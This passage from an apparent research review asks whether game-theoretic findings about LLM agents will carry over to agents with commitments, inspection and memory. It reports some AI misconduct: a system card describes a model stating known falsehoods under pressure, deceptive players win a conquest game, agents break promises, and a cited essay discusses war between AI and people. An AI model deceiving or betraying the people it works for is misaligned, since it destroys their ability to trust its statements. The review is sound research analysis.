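Premise 1 overstates the reliability of some experiments, which don't reliably measure behaviour even in the game they describe. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, checked their earlier study of seven models against the raw transcripts. A limit on response length had made some models return empty answers, which the software had silently replaced with fixed moves. This invalidated the published profile of Kimi K2. Fixing another bug reversed a result about wording. Rewording the prompt of a bluffing game raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from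 8% to at least 65%, but left Claude Haiku's near 59%.

Results can depend on the units of the payoffs as well as on wording. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changes how much models cooperate, although in theory it should make no difference. Results this sensitive to scale may not carry over to another talk-only experiment, let alone to agents with new capacities.

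A model's average cooperation rate in one condition can also mislead. In the human data used by *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. The model Qwen always cooperated in both conditions. Phi came fairly close to the human average with fixed partners but diverged widely when partners changed, so a researcher who tested only fixed partners might have thought it was a good stand-in for people.

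The direction of an effect may be more reliable than its size. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) studied a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself alarm the other. The main effects, including the effect of communication, were stable across different models.

Premise 2 is mostly right, but some capacities do more than add a move. Inspection and memory change an agent's information, and self-modification can change its goals. Some of the "new" moves, such as contracts between firms and escrow for buyers, already exist outside the laboratory, but most experiments leave them out. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) acknowledges that its ten-round games may be too short for reputations to form and that its groups of three may be too small for studying coalitions.

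Premise 3 is true of best responses, but models don't always choose them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The prompts announced the number of rounds, so players knew that nobody could punish a defection in the last round. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten.

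Gemini's cooperation evidently depended on the threat of punishment, so a capacity that strengthens or removes that threat should change its behaviour. Claude's cooperation is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not reason backwards from the last round. Copying the partner's last move could also explain the result. Over the whole experiment, Claude cooperated 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. If about 59% of its partners cooperated in round nine, these rates would produce 57% cooperation in round ten.

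Models can also seem to ignore incentives without actually ignoring them. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation between repeated partners hardly changed when the chance of another round varied between 70% and 90%. With the payoffs they used, cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever that chance is at least 50%, so theory doesn't predict a change. In their reputation games, however, models cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though this should weaken the incentive to cooperate.

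Premise 3 therefore predicts changes in behaviour only for agents that respond well to incentives. An agent may keep a habit after gaining a new capacity, even if the habit harms it, until developers train the habit away or users switch to another model.

### Incentives, dispositions and skills

Some findings are about incentives, such as GPT-5's apparent disregard for its assigned promises in the public goods game. To predict how a finding like this will change, a researcher can work out which behavior the payoffs reward once the new moves are available.

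Other findings are about disposition, such as honesty, fairness or reluctance to threaten. New moves may leave a disposition intact, but new training can change it quickly. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's "mini" models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Greater capability doesn't guarantee honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, then its most capable model, reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

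A disposition measured in one game may not predict behaviour in another. Affonso found that models which cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less in bargaining. A developer who wants to know whether a model will make threats therefore has to test for that directly.

Findings about skill, such as GPT-4o's frequent failure to delegate to well-designed mediators, concern what a model can work out or carry out. Such failures are the least likely to last, because developers have strong reasons to fix them. In Affonso's data, the 25 models already differed much less in strategic reasoning and coordination than in cooperation.

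The same failure can come from disposition or from lack of skill. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separated the two in a task where helping others had no downside for the helper. Models that understood the task but withheld help helped more when offered tiny rewards, while those that had trouble carrying out the task did better with explicit protocols.

### Whether stronger models cooperate more

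Results on capability and cooperation are mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step cooperated less in public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first, which suggests that reasoning is not the only cause. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, some stronger models helped less than weaker ones even though they lost nothing by helping.

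*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) found the opposite trend among 41 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models played closer to the best outcome for the group, and reasoning versions did no worse than others. But making a model ten times larger moved its play only about 6% of the way from the selfish equilibrium to the group's best outcome. The choice of game mattered far more, since play came near the group's best outcome 64% of the time in the weakest-link game and 2.4% of the time in the public goods game.

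That difference may explain some of the disagreement. A stronger model may be better at coordinating when everyone gains from it, and at noticing when it can gain by free-riding. It may also play more consistently. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a line of research in which models play more deterministically as they become more capable. If a model cooperates half the time, its successor might therefore always cooperate or never cooperate.

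Models' views on decision theory also change with capability. These views matter because an agent that follows evidential decision theory may cooperate with a copy of itself without any contract. DTBench tests them with 407 questions that have correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes, according to Epoch AI. Models that answer more of the 407 correctly tend to favour evidential decision theory. The correlation is about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

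Training can push models the other way. In a small experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. A copy that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 2. The researchers rewarded each answer by how its score compared with others in the same group. Defectors always outscored cooperators within a group, so training favoured defection, even though a group of cooperators would have scored more in total.

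After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to answer that causal decision theory, which recommends defecting here, was correct. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential view to the causal one and two moved the other way. The set-up was artificial, and nobody knows how large this effect is in ordinary training. Still, a developer that rewards agents for outscoring their rivals could unintentionally undo the trend towards the evidential view.

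### Four findings with the capacities added

Models often break promises to cooperate in one-shot games, largely because of their incentives. Credible commitments should reverse this finding, much as enforceable contracts turned defection into cooperation in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. If agents could reliably read each other's fixed programs, the finding could reverse without a court or mediator.

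If agents could commit to their demands, the finding that ruthless negotiators do badly because others walk away should weaken, and could reverse. Suppose a ruthless agent demands 80 points out of 100, while a warm one settles for 50. The ruthless agent earns less if more than 37.5% of its counterparts walk away. But if it could prove that it was unable to accept less than 80, a counterpart that cared only about points would take the remaining 20, and the ruthless agent would earn more than the warm one. The finding would hold only if counterparts tended to refuse unfair offers even when refusing left them with fewer points.

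If both negotiators can commit, easy agreement may turn into deadlock. The same capacity can therefore help in one game and do damage in another, as two examples from earlier sections show:

| | Payoff with talk only | Payoff with commitments |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 each | 3 each, if both accept a contract to cooperate |
| Dividing 100 | 50 each, if both stay flexible | 32 each on average, if each can lock in a demand of 80 |

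A forecaster who relied on talk-only results would be too pessimistic about the Prisoner's Dilemma and too optimistic about dividing the pie.

The finding that messages make repeated play more cooperative should hold more strongly for agents with persistent memory, because they have more to lose by breaking a promise if future partners can find out about it. Memory should strengthen only the part of the effect that comes from the messages' content, since unrelated filler text also made some models' play steadier. Memory could also weaken the effect if agents never forgive mistakes.

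Several capacities should weaken the finding that deceptive players win more often in the conquest game. Inspection could expose their plans, a lasting record would follow them into later games, and a binding alliance would stop them from attacking an ally. But only one player can win the game, so no one would sign an alliance that lasted to the end unless the allies could share the prize. If they could, the main danger would shift from betrayal within the alliance to harm to those outside it.

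### Reasons to expect some transfer

The strongest reason to expect findings about current models to carry over is that theory often allows several outcomes. Folk theorems allow both fair and lopsided agreements, so agents' dispositions may decide which one they reach. When a published strategy in Glass's game left the choice open, all three judge models chose to share. In Affonso's ultimatum games, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%. If agents with new capacities keep such habits, they may settle on roughly equal terms even where theory permits much worse ones.

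Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that in a war between AI systems and people, the structure of the game will matter more than the structure of the agents playing it. Goldstein also doubts that human habits of restraint will carry over. Countries at war can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities, but an AI may have nothing comparable. Similarly, an equal split may be hard to identify when two agents want different things.

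Kumar and colleagues found direct evidence that dispositions carry over from one task to another. They had teams of the models from their games analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game produced more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for several factors, including general ability. However, the agents in each team shared a goal and gained no new capacities. The result therefore supports transfer between tasks for the same model, which is easier than transfer to a later model with new ways to bind or inspect its partners.

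Future agents' capacities may also differ less from current ones than talk-only experiments suggest, because law, escrow and payment limits already allow some commitment. If inspection and the other capacities improve gradually, researchers can check at each stage which findings still hold.

Gradual change can itself be dangerous if one side gains power faster than the other. Goldstein uses a standard model of war to explain why. Suppose two sides contest resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each. If one side will soon have a 90% chance, fighting later will be worth nothing to the other side, and it can then expect to be left with almost nothing. The declining side may therefore attack now. Both sides would prefer a deal that guaranteed the declining side 45, but the rising side can't make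 that promise credible just by talking. A binding commitment could prevent this war, so it matters whether reliable commitments become possible before or after large shifts in power.

Early systems may also shape later ones. An agent can lock a successor into a demand, and people may keep contracts and protocols designed around older models. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that future AIs' incentives to use safe Pareto improvements could depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and people, because agents' views on decision theory aren't self-correcting. Today's dispositions could therefore matter even if no current model remains in use.

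The center is nevertheless unsure how well evidence from current AIs will transfer to future ones. It plans to test when models endorse commitments or reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, but still expects to benefit from refining the tests, and thinks concrete examples would help safety teams at AI companies. If the results are less informative than it hopes, it plans to focus on theory and on preparing to use AI research assistants.

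### Experiments that would help

A researcher can isolate the effect of a capacity by keeping the model, game and prompt fixed and adding only that capacity. Tewolde and colleagues came close to this with contracts and mediators. The contract or mediator has to work as described, unlike the contract in Cobben and colleagues' version of Chicken, which existed only in the prompt. A useful control would describe a contract in the same words, but the software wouldn't enforce it and the models would know it was unenforceable. Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of reading about contracts.

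The experiment should include a game of dividing a pie as well as a Prisoner's Dilemma, since commitments may help in one and hurt in the other. It should also test capacities in combination. Suppose that agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be able to bind themselves to conditional programs, and may be able to read each other's programs. In theory, payoff-maximising agents would get the following:

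| | Can't read the partner's program | Can read the partner's program |
|---|---|---|
| Can't bind themselves | 1 each | 1 each |
| Can bind themselves | 1 each | Up to 3 each |

If two capacities have an effect only when an agent has both, an experiment that added one at a time would show no effect from either, wrongly suggesting that neither matters. Five capacities give 32 possible combinations, including the one with no added capacities. Testing only that baseline, each capacity alone and every pair would take 16.

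Keeping the capacity fixed and varying the model's strength would show which effects depend on skill. In Tewolde and colleagues' games with mediation, GPT-4o achieved 24% of the gains from full cooperation, Qwen3-30B 58%, GPT-5.2 76% and the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash 87%. Stronger models seem to make better use of a mediator, but these models also differ in other ways, including who developed them. Comparing several sizes of model from one family, or one model at several levels of reasoning effort, would be more informative.

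The partners need to stay the same too. Claude Opus 4.6, which usually copied its partner's last move, would cooperate about 75% of the time if its partners cooperated 80% of the time, but only about 22% if they cooperated 20% of the time. In Affonso's study, 16 mostly cheaper models played against both each other and fixed strategies, while nine leading models played only against fixed strategies. Anthropic's cheaper models cooperated about 40% of the time and its leading ones about 70%, but this difference may be partly due to their different partners. The trends for OpenAI's mini models and Google's Flash models don't have this problem, because those models all played under the same conditions.

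Researchers could also keep the capacity and model size fixed and change the model's disposition through training. Hua and colleagues trained a small model to bargain much more firmly. If a little training for toughness makes agents that can commit deadlock instead of agreeing, the original agreement depended on a disposition that any developer could remove.

Researchers could also publish predictions before the next generation of models comes out. For each finding, they would state which capacity they will add, which way behaviour should move, and what result would prove the prediction wrong. They would fix several prompt wordings and payoff scales in advance, along with rules for handling invalid answers. Affonso registered tests with different cover stories and goals but did not run them at scale, and tested each leading model only once in each condition. Reliably detecting a rise in cooperation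 from 50% to 60% takes roughly 390 independent games in each condition.

Researchers should compare predictions based on incentives with two simpler ones, that the next model will behave like the last and that recent trends will continue. Trends alone can mislead. Cooperation had declined across OpenAI's models to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, and extrapolating that decline would have predicted almost no cooperation from GPT-5.4, which cooperated 48.4% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.4 is a larger model and faced different partners.
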